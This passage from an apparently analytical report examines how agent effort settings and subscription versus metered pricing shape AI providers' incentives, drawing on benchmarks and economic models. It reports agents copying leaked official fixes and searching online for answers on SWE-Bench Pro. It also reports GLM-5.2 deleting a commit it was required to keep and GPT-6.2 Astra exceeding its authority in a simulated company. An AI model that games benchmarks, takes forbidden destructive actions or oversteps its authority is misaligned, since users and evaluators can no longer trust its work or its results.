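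A provider that lowers the default effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, therefore saves compute on tasks that still succeed but causes some others to fail. The average saving doesn't show how many users got worse work.

### What agents do differently at higher effort

Agents check their own work more at higher effort. Sun and colleagues had a model label the actions in a sample of runs and counted the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of these steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

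More checking doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive information from a code repository. It passed at the lower effort setting. At its highest setting it checked more, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that the task required it to keep.

Agents also looked up existing answers more often at higher effort. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally included later versions of the code, in which developers had already fixed the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at xhigh. With reasoning off, it solved one task from the description in 15 calls, at a cost of $0.19. At xhigh, it did the same work, found the official fix, replaced its own code with a copy and confirmed that the two files matched. That run took 27 calls and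 cost $1.00.

Much of the apparent benefit of high effort on this benchmark came from copying. After Sun and colleagues removed the old history and blocked most internet access, GPT-5.6-sol scored 59.1% at both low and xhigh effort, compared with 61.4% and 77.3% before. At xhigh, it still tried to find answers online on 68.2% of tasks, without success. All eight models scored lower after the correction, by 11 to 30 points at their highest settings.

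Higher effort also helps newer models, mainly by reducing how often they leave required work undone, which is what a shortfall consists of. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) placed agents in simulated companies for a working day, with other models playing their colleagues. It tested 11 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and ran nine of them at two effort levels. At the higher level, the agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often. In two of three runs at its highest effort, GPT-6.2 Astra, working as a television programming director, overstepped its authority by offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

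### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If nobody can tell beforehand how much effort a task needs, an agent can start at a low setting and switch to a higher one only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues tested this policy with their recorded runs. They checked the result at the lowest setting with the benchmark's verifier and used a fresh run at the highest setting only if the first had failed. This policy keeps every low-effort success, so it solves every task that either run solves.

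Let *p* be the share of tasks that low effort solves, and let *c*<sub>L</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub> be the average costs of a low-effort run and a high-effort run. If a retry costs the same as an average high-effort run, starting with low effort and retrying failures at high effort costs *c*<sub>L</sub> + (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>H</sub> per task. This is cheaper than always using high effort when *c*<sub>L</sub> is less than *p* × *c*<sub>H</sub>. For example, if low effort solves 76% of tasks at 40% of the price, this approach costs 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64 times as much as always using high effort, a saving of 36%. GPT-5.6-sol's figures on Terminal-Bench were close to these, but its actual saving was 17%, probably because the tasks that low effort fails are harder and more expensive than average.

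Its success rate also rose, from 83.0% with xhigh alone to 88.6% with escalation. On Terminal-Bench, escalation improved the success rate of all eight models but lowered the cost for only four. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes the same limit for a method that starts with a small model and moves to a large one. If most tasks are hard, most first attempts fail and the user pays for both models.

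Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE data to separate this from the effect of higher effort, comparing escalation with two attempts at the same setting. In both cases, the second attempt took place only if the first failed.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
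| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks. Escalating from low effort saved money but lowered the success rate. For GPT-5.6-sol, it cost 37% less and the success rate fell by 3 points. For GPT-5.6-luna, the success rate fell by 13 points because the low-effort attempts almost always failed.

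A small experiment in *Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026) also suggests that repeating attempts without reasoning soon brings little benefit. A model had up to ten tries at each of 225 programming exercises, with reasoning off, and saw the failed test output after each unsuccessful try. It solved 198 within four tries and only 7 more in the next six. When Hudes switched reasoning on after the fourth try, the same model solved 215 to 222 in total. Hudes ran the ten-try baseline only once and tuned the schedule on the same exercises, so the size of the benefit from switching reasoning on is uncertain.

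All of these methods need a verifier to decide when to escalate. When Sun and colleagues let the model choose its own effort level from the task description, it did not consistently do better than a random choice. Asking a model to judge the finished work is also unreliable. Barres and colleagues had five models assess workdays without the list of checks, and four flagged only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. Suppose low effort solves 70 of 100 tasks and a judge flags 9 of the 30 failures. The harness reruns those 9, and the user receives the other 21 failures as finished work.

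### Why token counts can't measure a shortfall

Token use is an imperfect sign of how thorough an agent has been. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more expensive runs were more accurate, using eight older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted 500 software problems four times, and the researchers ranked the four runs from cheapest to most expensive. Token use on the same task could differ by a factor of 30. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

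Failed runs are often the longest. Every model in that experiment used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them did. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compared harnesses on a single software task, agents read a median of 181,806 tokens in failed runs and 81,510 in completed runs. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern and points out that a difficult situation can cause both the failure and the extra work, so the pattern doesn't show that writing more causes failure. Longer runs did better in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but each agent kept its best score, so a later mistake couldn't lower its result.

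*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how much useful work it does. For each of 191 tasks, people listed the facts and intermediate results that a solution might need, and software recorded which steps produced something new from the list. GPT-6.1 Sol solved one task in 3 steps without leaving anything out, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 15 steps to solve it. In each run, 2 steps produced new evidence. The measure can miss a useful step if its result isn't on the list.

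Companies that judge staff by their token spending face the same problem. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra tokens went to research and planning, which commits don't record, so they weren't necessarily wasted.

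An agent may use few tokens because it is efficient or because it skipped half the job, and it may use many because it worked carefully, got stuck in a loop or copied an answer. Token records may help an auditor check whether a provider delivered the effort level it charged for. Measuring a shortfall in effort also requires checking the result and finding evidence that the agent could have done the missing part.

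## What does a provider gain or lose from an agent's effort under flat-rate and metered pricing?

An agent that stops early uses fewer tokens. This saves the provider money under a flat-rate subscription but costs it revenue under metered pricing. The strength of each incentive depends on what a token costs to serve, the usage limit, and whether the provider has computing capacity to spare.

### Profit from one user

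Suppose a user consumes *T* million tokens a month, and each million costs the provider *c* to serve. If the user pays a flat monthly fee *F*, the provider's profit is *F* − *cT*. If the user instead pays a metered price *p* per million tokens, the profit is (*p* − *c*)*T*. Each extra million tokens therefore lowers profit by *c* under the flat fee and raises it by *p* − *c* under metering.

As an invented example, suppose the fee is $20 and the user consumes 30 million tokens a month. A million tokens cost $1 to serve and sell for $4. The agent then starts doing less on each task, and token use falls by 40%.

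| | 30 million tokens | 18 million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's profit, flat rate | −$10 | $2 | +$12 |
| Provider's profit, metered | $90 | $54 | −$36 |
| User's bill, flat rate | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| User's bill, metered | $120 | $72 | −$48 |

The flat-rate user pays the same for less work, and the provider keeps the whole $12 saving no matter what work the agent skipped. The user loses nothing if the agent skipped rerunning tests that had already passed, but may get a broken program if it skipped reading the file that contained the requirements.

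These figures assume that the user doesn't react, but a user who gets unfinished work may run the task again. If half the tasks need a second run of the same length, token use falls only to 27 million and the flat-rate saving shrinks to $3. If every task needs a second run, token use rises to 36 million and the flat-rate loss grows from $10 to $16. Under metering, those second runs would raise the provider's profit from $90 to $108, as long as the user was willing to keep trying.

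Users can also cancel. A flat-rate subscriber who consumes 5 million tokens a month earns the provider $15, and a 40% cut in token use would raise that to $17. The provider would still lose money overall from the cut if more than about 12% of such subscribers left because of it. But a subscriber who consumes 30 million tokens costs the provider $10 a month more than they pay, so it would save money if they cancelled. The threat of cancelling therefore protects light users from reduced effort better than heavy ones, unless the provider expects heavy users to become profitable later.

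### How usage limits change the incentive

Now suppose the subscription has a monthly limit of 30 million tokens, and each task takes 1 million tokens at full effort or 600,000 at reduced effort.

| Tasks the user wants done | Tokens at full effort | Tokens at reduced effort | Provider's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 million | 9 million | $6 |
| 40 | 30 million (30 tasks attempted) | 24 million (all 40 attempted) | $6 |
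| 60 | 30 million (30 tasks attempted) | 30 million (50 tasks attempted) | $0 |

A subscriber who always reaches the limit costs the provider $30 at either level of effort, because reduced effort only spreads the same tokens over more tasks. Reduced effort saves money only on subscribers who stay below the limit, or who would stay below it if each task used fewer tokens. The provider has to lower the limit to save money on its heaviest users.

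This reasoning holds only if the limit counts tokens. Until June 2026, GitHub's Copilot coding assistant counted "premium requests" instead. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. If the limit were 30 requests, a subscriber who used all 30 would cost the provider $30 at full effort and $18 at reduced effort. A provider that counts requests therefore gains from reduced effort on every request, including those from its heaviest users.

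Some plans let a subscriber who reaches the limit buy more tokens at the metered price. If the agent works at full effort, the subscriber who wants 40 tasks done uses the 30 million tokens in the plan and buys another 10 million for $40. The provider takes in $60, spends $40 on serving and earns $20. If the agent works at reduced effort, the subscriber never reaches the limit and the provider loses $4. The provider therefore does better with this subscriber if the agent is thorough or wastes tokens.

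### The opposite temptation under metering

Under metering, a provider can raise its profit by selling more tokens or by spending less to serve each token while charging the same price. If the agent in the example used 20% more tokens, the provider's profit would rise from $90 to $108 and the user's bill from $120 to $144. If the provider halved its serving cost, for instance by substituting a smaller model without telling the user, its profit would rise to $105 and the bill would stay the same. Users may find the substitution harder to notice than extra tokens, and it can leave work unfinished even though they pay for every token. A provider could also bill for tokens that the model never produced, which is a separate problem.

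More tokens don't always mean more useful work. When GPT-5.6-sol copied the official fix in Sun and colleagues' test, the run cost about five times as much as one that had solved the same task without copying. Metered pricing pays the provider for tokens, which removes its reason to stop an agent early but doesn't give it a reason to make the extra work useful.

The main restraint on padding metered work is the risk of losing profitable customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In the example, padding the work by 20% earns an extra $18 a month but puts $90 at risk, so the padding is profitable only if it drives away fewer than one customer in six.

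Anthropic has also been encouraging business customers to sign multiyear contracts with a fixed minimum spend and lower token prices. Below the minimum, such a contract works like a flat rate. A customer who has committed to $150 a month but uses only $120 worth of tokens still pays $150, so the provider gains from each token the agent doesn't use.

### Scarce computing capacity

The cost of serving a token depends on whether the provider has idle computers. If it has already paid for computers that are sitting idle, it spends almost nothing extra to serve another million tokens. When all its computers are busy, those tokens take capacity from another customer or from the company's own research, and the revenue or research it gives up is an opportunity cost. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who argued in January 2025 that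 reasoning models had brought marginal costs, the costs of serving one more unit, back to the internet business.

The next table shows how the provider's profit changes in the example when the user consumes 12 million fewer tokens.

| Provider's capacity | Flat-rate user | Metered user |
|---|---|---|
| Idle and already paid for | $0 | −$48 |
| Available to buy or give up at $1 per million tokens | +$12 | −$36 |
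| Full, with metered customers waiting | +$48 | $0 |

When capacity is full, the provider can sell the 12 million tokens to someone else for $48, and its total serving cost doesn't change. Its gain from reduced effort by subscribers is then four times as large as in the basic example. It also no longer has a reason to want long runs from metered users, because it can sell everything it produces anyway. A provider may therefore have no financial reason to limit a subscriber's agent on a quiet night but a strong reason the next afternoon, when capacity is full.

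Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned share sale, describes the company's finances in detail. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company has $630 billion in infrastructure deals and cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't use it. If demand fell, Anthropic would have idle computers and little to gain from saving tokens.

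*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that the company made an operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts that loss at $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which cost more than its usual supply. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure fell from $2.08 to $1.72. When a company buys extra capacity at a high price, each token it avoids using saves it more than its average cost per token.

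Research also uses computers that could otherwise serve customers. Tully reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, while Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year. So at least $3.2 billion of the second quarter's computing spending went to something other than serving customers.

### What heavy subscribers cost

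The research firm SemiAnalysis bought every subscription that OpenAI and Anthropic sell and calculated the most a subscriber could use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. At metered list prices, that maximum was worth about $14,000 a month on OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT plan and about $8,000 on Anthropic's $200 Claude plan. The technology site tbreak points out that these figures are based on list prices, not what the providers spend.

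The newsletter Fireside Alpha (2026) reports a second estimate, from SemiAnalysis, that these plans break even when a subscriber uses between 5.7% and 10% of the allowance. Those percentages are consistent with a serving cost of a quarter of the list price, as in the example above. At that cost, a $200 fee covers $800 of use at list prices, which is 5.7% of OpenAI's $14,000 allowance and 10% of Anthropic's $8,000 allowance. A subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost OpenAI about $3,500 a month and Anthropic about $2,000.

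The cost could well be lower. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Anthropic keeps at least 85% of its API revenue after serving costs, which would put those costs at no more than 15% of the price. The Claude plan would then break even at about 17% of the allowance, and a subscriber who used all of it would cost at most $1,200. Fireside Alpha also gives a lower maximum for OpenAI's plan, about $12,000. By any of these estimates, the heaviest subscribers cost far more than they pay, but the size of the loss is uncertain by roughly a factor of two.

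Despite such losses, subscriptions as a whole evidently make money, at least before the cost of research and staff, because light subscribers make up for heavy ones. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about $13.1 billion of it from business customers who pay for what they consume. The remaining $3.2 billion would have covered the entire $2.4 billion cost of serving tokens, even if all those tokens had gone to other customers.

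The same figures show that Anthropic would lose money if it reduced effort everywhere. If all of its agents had used 40% fewer tokens in that half-year, it would have saved about $1 billion in serving costs and lost about $5.2 billion in metered revenue. This assumes that customers wouldn't have bought more tasks at the lower cost per task, and that the company had no other buyers for the freed capacity. But the estimated loss is about five times the saving, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that tokens still brought in most of the revenue in the third quarter, with subscriptions bringing in less.

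A provider that earns most of its revenue from metered customers has the strongest financial reason to reduce effort in products that mainly serve subscribers. For example, it could lower the default effort setting in an app or send subscribers' requests to a cheaper model. Training a model to stop early would be a poorly targeted way to save money, because the same model also serves the metered customers.

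### How providers changed their prices in 2026

GitHub wrote that Copilot had grown from an assistant inside a code editor into a system that runs long sessions with many steps. GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost under its old flat-rate pricing, which it called "no longer sustainable". From 1 June 2026, it replaced premium requests with credits that users spend on tokens at each model's published API price.

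The monthly fees stayed the same. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits and the $39 plan includes $39, with the option to buy more. If serving costs a quarter of the list price, a subscriber who uses all the credits in the $10 plan costs $2.50 to serve, so GitHub can no longer lose money on heavy use. It still saves money when a subscriber leaves credits unspent, but at most $2.50 on that plan. Companies can pool their employees' credits, which should leave fewer unspent.

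The old incentive persisted for customers on annual plans, who kept paying by the request until their plans expired. GitHub made each use of a model count as more requests, which limits how often these customers can use it, but a shorter run on any given request still costs GitHub less.

In May 2026, Anthropic announced a similar change, but withdrew it before it took effect. Subscribers who used outside agent tools would have drawn on a separate monthly credit instead of their ordinary usage limits. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude, listed the planned credits as $20, $100 or $200 a month, depending on the plan. Once the credit ran out, users would have paid API prices. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) presented the announcement as a sign that unlimited subscriptions might not last, because agents use computing power far faster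 than people do.

The change was due on 15 June, but Anthropic paused it that day and agent use continued to count towards subscribers' ordinary limits, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Since 7 October, some of the larger plans have also included monthly API credits, which subscribers can spend on agents they run through a developer account. Agents run under the subscription itself still draw on its usage limit, so Anthropic still has a flat-rate incentive to save tokens on them.

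Another Anthropic plan tied flat-rate access to capacity. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, subscriptions would reportedly include Claude Fable 5 only until 22 June 2026. After that, subscribers would have to pay for it with metered credits unless Anthropic found enough capacity. Anthropic suspended the model days after its launch, so nobody learned whether the switch would have happened.

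OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT subscriptions, and Axios reported that Anthropic's new limits gave OpenAI an opening to attract heavy users. On the arithmetic above, these are the customers a flat-rate provider would benefit most from losing. The Tom's Guide article offers a possible explanation for wanting them: cheap subscriptions build habits and win market share while competition is still open. If OpenAI expects today's heavy users to bring in more revenue later, it has a reason to serve them well at a loss. This weakens its incentive to reduce their agents' effort for as long as it is willing to pay for growth.

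### Steering a model by changing the payoffs

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, built a small model that responds to a provider's pricing. They trained it to treat a conversation as a game between itself and the user. Before it answers, the model writes a table of payoffs for each combination of moves. The user's next question can be vague or detailed, and the model can answer directly, ask a clarifying question, or do both. The model chooses the move with the highest joint welfare, √(*UL*), where *U* is the user's payoff and *L* is the model's. Because the payoffs are multiplied, a move that gives either side nothing scores zero.

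The researchers observe that a provider prefers short replies under a subscription and long ones under metered pricing, while users care about length only when they pay per token. To switch a model from subscription to API pricing, the researchers stopped it just after it wrote the payoff table, subtracted a penalty for token costs from the user's payoffs, and let it continue from the altered table.

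That can change a decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clarifying question is worth 3 to the user and 2 to the model, and a direct answer is worth 2 to each. The joint scores are √6 ≈ 2.4 and √4 = 2, so the model asks the question. If the user's payoff falls by 2 for the question, which leads to a longer exchange, and by 0.5 for the direct answer, the scores become √2 ≈ 1.4 and √3 ≈ 1.7, and the model answers directly. In the paper's example, the reply also changed from a clarifying question to a direct answer, without any retraining.

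Zhu and colleagues show this with sample outputs but give no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the method works. Their model had 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and answered questions instead of carrying out long tasks. The switch also took the user's costs into account, even though a metered provider would have earned more from the longer exchange. The experiment shows that a model can respond to a change in pricing, but not that any provider steers a model this way for profit.

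The paper's training results measure more directly how payoffs affect token use. They compare versions of the same model trained on different rewards. The user's reward penalised long reasoning, and the model's own reward did not. On a set of ambiguous questions, the version trained only on the user's reward averaged 1,682 tokens per answer, including reasoning. The version trained only on the model's reward averaged more than twice as many, at 4,060. Their answers scored almost the same, at 0.900 and 0.907 out of 1.

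Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider could alter the payoffs to benefit itself at the user's expense. They argue that their method makes this easier to catch because the table shows the trade-off. This safeguard works only if someone outside the company can read the table, and providers often hide a model's reasoning from users.

### Evidence that providers act on the incentive

The best evidence that costs influence what subscribers get comes from GitHub. Shortly before it announced the new pricing, GitHub temporarily restricted its individual plans and stopped letting businesses sign up for Copilot by themselves. It said this was to protect reliability and performance, and promised to loosen usage limits once customers paid by the token. Under the old pricing, GitHub openly let users who ran out of premium requests continue with a cheaper model, but it ended that option when it introduced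 credits. Neither the restrictions nor the switch to a cheaper model involved telling an agent to do less on a task.

Anthropic's lower default effort setting in Claude Code saves computing on flat-rate subscribers' runs, but its lower default for Claude Opus 5.5 also applies to developers who pay for each token. By simple arithmetic, this would reduce Anthropic's revenue if it had spare capacity. Anthropic may have been short of capacity, wanted to keep customers' bills down, or found that the newer model needed less effort for the same result. A lower default therefore doesn't show that a provider reduced effort to save itself money.

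In September 2025, after users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs and said that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. If true, this rules out temporary cuts in quality to save capacity when it is scarce, though users have no easy way to check. The statement also doesn't cover a lasting change to a default setting, which would save money at all hours.

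## When does a provider do best by serving the user worse?

A subscriber who gets a bad result may ask again, which uses more computing, or may give up and perhaps cancel. A cheap model therefore saves the provider less than its low cost per attempt suggests. In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) models a game between one provider and one subscriber who pays a fixed fee, and works out when the cheap model is still the provider's best choice.

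### When the subscriber keeps trying

The provider has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. It decides which one gets the task, and how often to escalate to the reasoning model after the standard one fails. The subscriber knows this policy and decides whether to try again after a failure or abandon the task. Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs the provider *c* in computing. Waiting for each attempt reduces the subscriber's payoff by *t*, and a success is worth *V* to them. If the subscriber abandons the task, the provider loses *P*, the chance of a cancellation multiplied by the future profit it would lose.

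Another attempt is worthwhile for the subscriber if *pV* is greater than *t*. A failure doesn't change this comparison, so a subscriber who finds one attempt worthwhile continues until the task succeeds, after 1/*p* attempts on average. Suppose that *V* is 1 and the two models have these invented values:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Delay per attempt, *t* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
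| Provider's cost per attempt, *c* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Subscriber's gain from one attempt, *pV* − *t* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Provider's expected cost, *c*/*p* | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Subscriber's expected utility, *V* − *t*/*p* | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The subscriber keeps trying with either model, so the provider picks the standard one. This saves the provider 0.22 and leaves the subscriber 0.33 worse off. Escalating after the first failure would cost the provider 0.49, still more than letting the subscriber retry with the standard model.

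The provider and the subscriber prefer different models because the provider wants the lowest computing cost per success, *c*/*p*, while the subscriber wants the lowest delay per success, *t*/*p*. The provider would choose the reasoning model too if its cost fell below 0.3 per attempt, but the conflict would remain if both models became cheaper in the same proportion.

### When a larger penalty helps

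*P* has no effect on this result, because the subscriber never abandons the task. A patient subscriber gives the provider no reason to use the better model, however much profit a cancellation would cost. The penalty matters only when a failure might make the subscriber give up, as in two variations on the example:

| Change to the example | What the subscriber does after a failure | Provider's best choice |
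|---|---|---|
| None | Tries again with either model | Standard model, whatever *P* is |
| Standard model's delay rises to 0.4 | Gives up on the standard model unless escalation is likely enough | Standard model only if *P* is below 0.41; above that, it also escalates 13% of failures |
| The task is worth only 0.3 | Gives up on either model | Standard model if *P* is below 0.67, reasoning model above that |

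When the task is worth only 0.3, the provider expects to lose 0.1 + 0.7*P* with the standard model and 0.5 + 0.1*P* with the reasoning model. These losses are equal when *P* is about 0.67, so a larger penalty gets the subscriber the better model. When the standard model's delay is 0.4, a large penalty helps the subscriber very little, because the provider escalates just often enough to make retrying worthwhile. The subscriber ends up no better off than if they had given up after the first failure.

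### Deliberate delay

A provider can also save money by making its service slow enough that people stop retrying. In the original example, the standard model's delay is 0.2 and the provider's expected cost is 0.33. If the provider raises the delay to just above 0.3, retrying is no longer worthwhile, so the subscriber gives up after one failure. The provider's cost becomes 0.1 + 0.7*P*. This is 0.17 if *P* is 0.1, about half the original cost, but 0.45 if *P* is 0.5, in which case the provider does better by answering quickly.

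Mahmood proves that deliberate delay lowers the provider's costs whenever *P*, the cost of losing the subscriber's goodwill, is no greater than the cost of finishing the task, which is the lowest *c*/*p* among its models (0.33 here). Mahmood compares the delay to a hidden price increase by a provider that can't raise its fee because of competition.

Whether this condition holds in practice depends on how much an abandoned task costs a provider. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) assumes, without measurements, that the provider loses $7.20 when the task is a casual user's, $100 when it is an agent's and $144 when it is a specialist's. On Sun and colleagues' coding tasks, GPT-5.6-sol cost an average of $1.24 per task at xhigh effort, so if Sanabria's figures were right, discouraging even casual users would be a mistake. A heavy subscriber who costs more than the monthly fee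 can also have a negative *P*. Mahmood's game doesn't cover this case, which would make delay even more profitable.

### How far the assumptions hold

In Mahmood's game, every retry has the same chance of success. In practice, a model that has failed a task several times is likely to fail again, as happened in Hudes's programming exercises.

This weakens the provider's reason to exploit the subscriber's patience. Suppose the standard model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, the reasoning model always solves 90% and never solves the rest, and the subscriber gives up after five failures. The provider's expected cost is then 0.38 + 0.7*P* with the standard model and 0.70 + 0.1*P* with the reasoning model. The provider should now use the reasoning model if the penalty *P* is above 0.53, whereas no penalty would have made it switch in the original game.

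The game also assumes that the subscriber knows each model's success rate and how the provider routes requests. Mahmood acknowledges that providers usually hide this, so users would have to learn it from experience. If every task were equally hard, they could learn quickly, because three failures in a row would happen one time in a thousand with the reasoning model but about a third of the time with the standard one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) points out that a user can't tell whether a bad result came from chance or from deliberate degradation.

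A client can't reliably guard against poor service by leaving at the first failure. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* considers contracts in which the client pays for good results and can leave at any time. If the client always leaves after the first failure, the payment at that point is always zero, so the provider has no reason to pay for a better model.

### Which users a provider would downgrade first

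During a surge in demand, a provider may be limited more by server time than by money, and a cheaper model can then make the shortage of server time worse. In one of Sanabria's examples, a strong model takes 100 milliseconds of server time per answer. A smaller model takes 60 milliseconds and draws half the power, but 60% of its answers fail, and 80% of the users who get a failed answer ask again. Each task then needs 1/(1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 1.92 attempts on average, or about 115 milliseconds. The smaller model therefore uses 42% less energy per task but 15% more server time.

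If the provider switches everyone to the smaller model when 33,300 requests are arriving each second, its servers can in principle complete 50,000 a second. But 24,000 of those come back as retries, so the queue grows faster than it did before the switch.

A shortage of servers can align the provider's interests with the user's. If the delays in Mahmood's example reflect server time, the standard model needs 0.67 units of it per finished task and the reasoning model needs 0.33. A provider with plenty of money but too few servers would choose the reasoning model, as the subscriber would.

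Sanabria proposes downgrading users first where this does the least damage per unit of server time saved. These users have simple tasks, rarely retry, and would cost the provider little if they cancelled. Agents retry often, so moving them to a weak model can use more capacity than it frees. When Sanabria fitted the method to Anthropic's range of models, the best choice for agents was Claude Opus 5 at medium effort. The strongest option took too long, and the weaker ones caused too many retries.

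This is advice to providers, and there is no evidence that they follow it. A 2026 Anthropic job advertisement, which Sanabria quotes, described the company's computing decisions as "only loosely tied to the user outcomes we ultimately care about", including customer retention. If that description was accurate, Anthropic was not yet making this calculation with any precision.

### How a default can steer the user

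A provider can influence how much an agent thinks even when users are free to choose. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) analyses a provider that sets a price per token and a default number of reasoning tokens. The user can keep the default, change it or leave.

More reasoning improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. With *r* reasoning tokens, the chance of a correct answer is *D* + *A*(1 − *e*<sup>−*br*</sup>), where *D* is the accuracy without reasoning, *A* is the most that reasoning can add, and *b* controls how quickly the gains run out. Let *v* be the value of a correct answer to the user, and *k* the user's cost per reasoning token, including both the price and the delay. One more token is worth *vAbe*<sup>−*br*</sup>. The user's best choice is the point at which this equals *k*:

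*r*\* = ln(*vAb*/*k*)/*b*

If *k* is greater than *vAb*, the user is better off with no reasoning at all.

The default matters only because keeping it is convenient. Without that convenience, the user would change it to their preferred amount, *r*\*. If avoiding the settings menu is worth δ to the user, they accept any default that is no more than δ worse than *r*\*, as long as using the service is still better than leaving. The acceptable defaults form a range around *r*\*, and the provider chooses within it. If the provider at least breaks even on an extra token, it sets the default at the top of the range. If it loses more on the token than it gains from better accuracy, it sets the default at the bottom. Otherwise it chooses the amount that suits it best, or the nearest amount the user will accept.

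The range can be wide even if δ is small, because modest changes in reasoning make little difference near the user's best choice, *r*\*. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from *r*\*, so if the convenience falls to a quarter of its original size, the range shrinks only to about half.

Gundogan and colleagues fitted the accuracy curve to two small open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, and chose the economic values themselves. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, they set the value of a correct answer at 250 and the convenience of the default at 5. The table uses their values to compare the provider's best metered price with a flat fee. They didn't model a flat fee, but it leads to the same choices as a token price of zero, as long as the fee doesn't drive the user away.

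| | Metered price | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the user would choose | about 1,800 | about 13,500 |
| Provider's default | about 4,200 | about 9,400 |
| Accuracy with the user's choice | 13% | 58% |
| Accuracy with the default | 28% | 48% |

When users pay by the token, the provider sets the default amount of reasoning higher than is best for them, and it did so on all five benchmarks. When users pay a flat fee, they want far more reasoning, because extra tokens take time but don't add to their bill. Each token still costs the provider money, so it sets the lowest default that subscribers will accept. Subscribers get more reasoning than users who pay by the token, but about 30% less than they would have chosen.

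A provider also benefits from accurate answers, because they improve its reputation and help it keep customers. In this example, its cost per token is about twice the subscriber's, because it includes computing as well as delay. The provider would therefore have to value each correct answer about twice as highly as the subscriber does to set the default at the level the subscriber would choose.

These results assume that users know the accuracy curve. A subscriber who doesn't know that another 4,100 tokens would raise accuracy by 10 points has no reason to open the settings menu. The provider could then set the default well below the range in the model without losing subscribers.

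### A weak plan can help sell a better one

Besides saving on computing, a provider may offer a worse service so that it can charge more for a better one. Suppose a provider sells a premium plan with a quality of 10 and a basic plan with a quality of 5. Casual users value each unit of quality at $10, so the provider charges $50 for the basic plan. Professionals value each unit at $20, so they would gain $50 from buying the basic plan ($100 of value for $50). The provider can therefore charge them at most $150 for the premium plan, which is worth $200 to them.

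If the provider lowers the basic plan's quality to 2, it has to cut that plan's price to $20, but it can raise the premium price to $180. If it has equal numbers of professionals and casual users, its revenue stays the same and it spends less on computing. If it has more professionals than casual users, it would gain even if computing were free.

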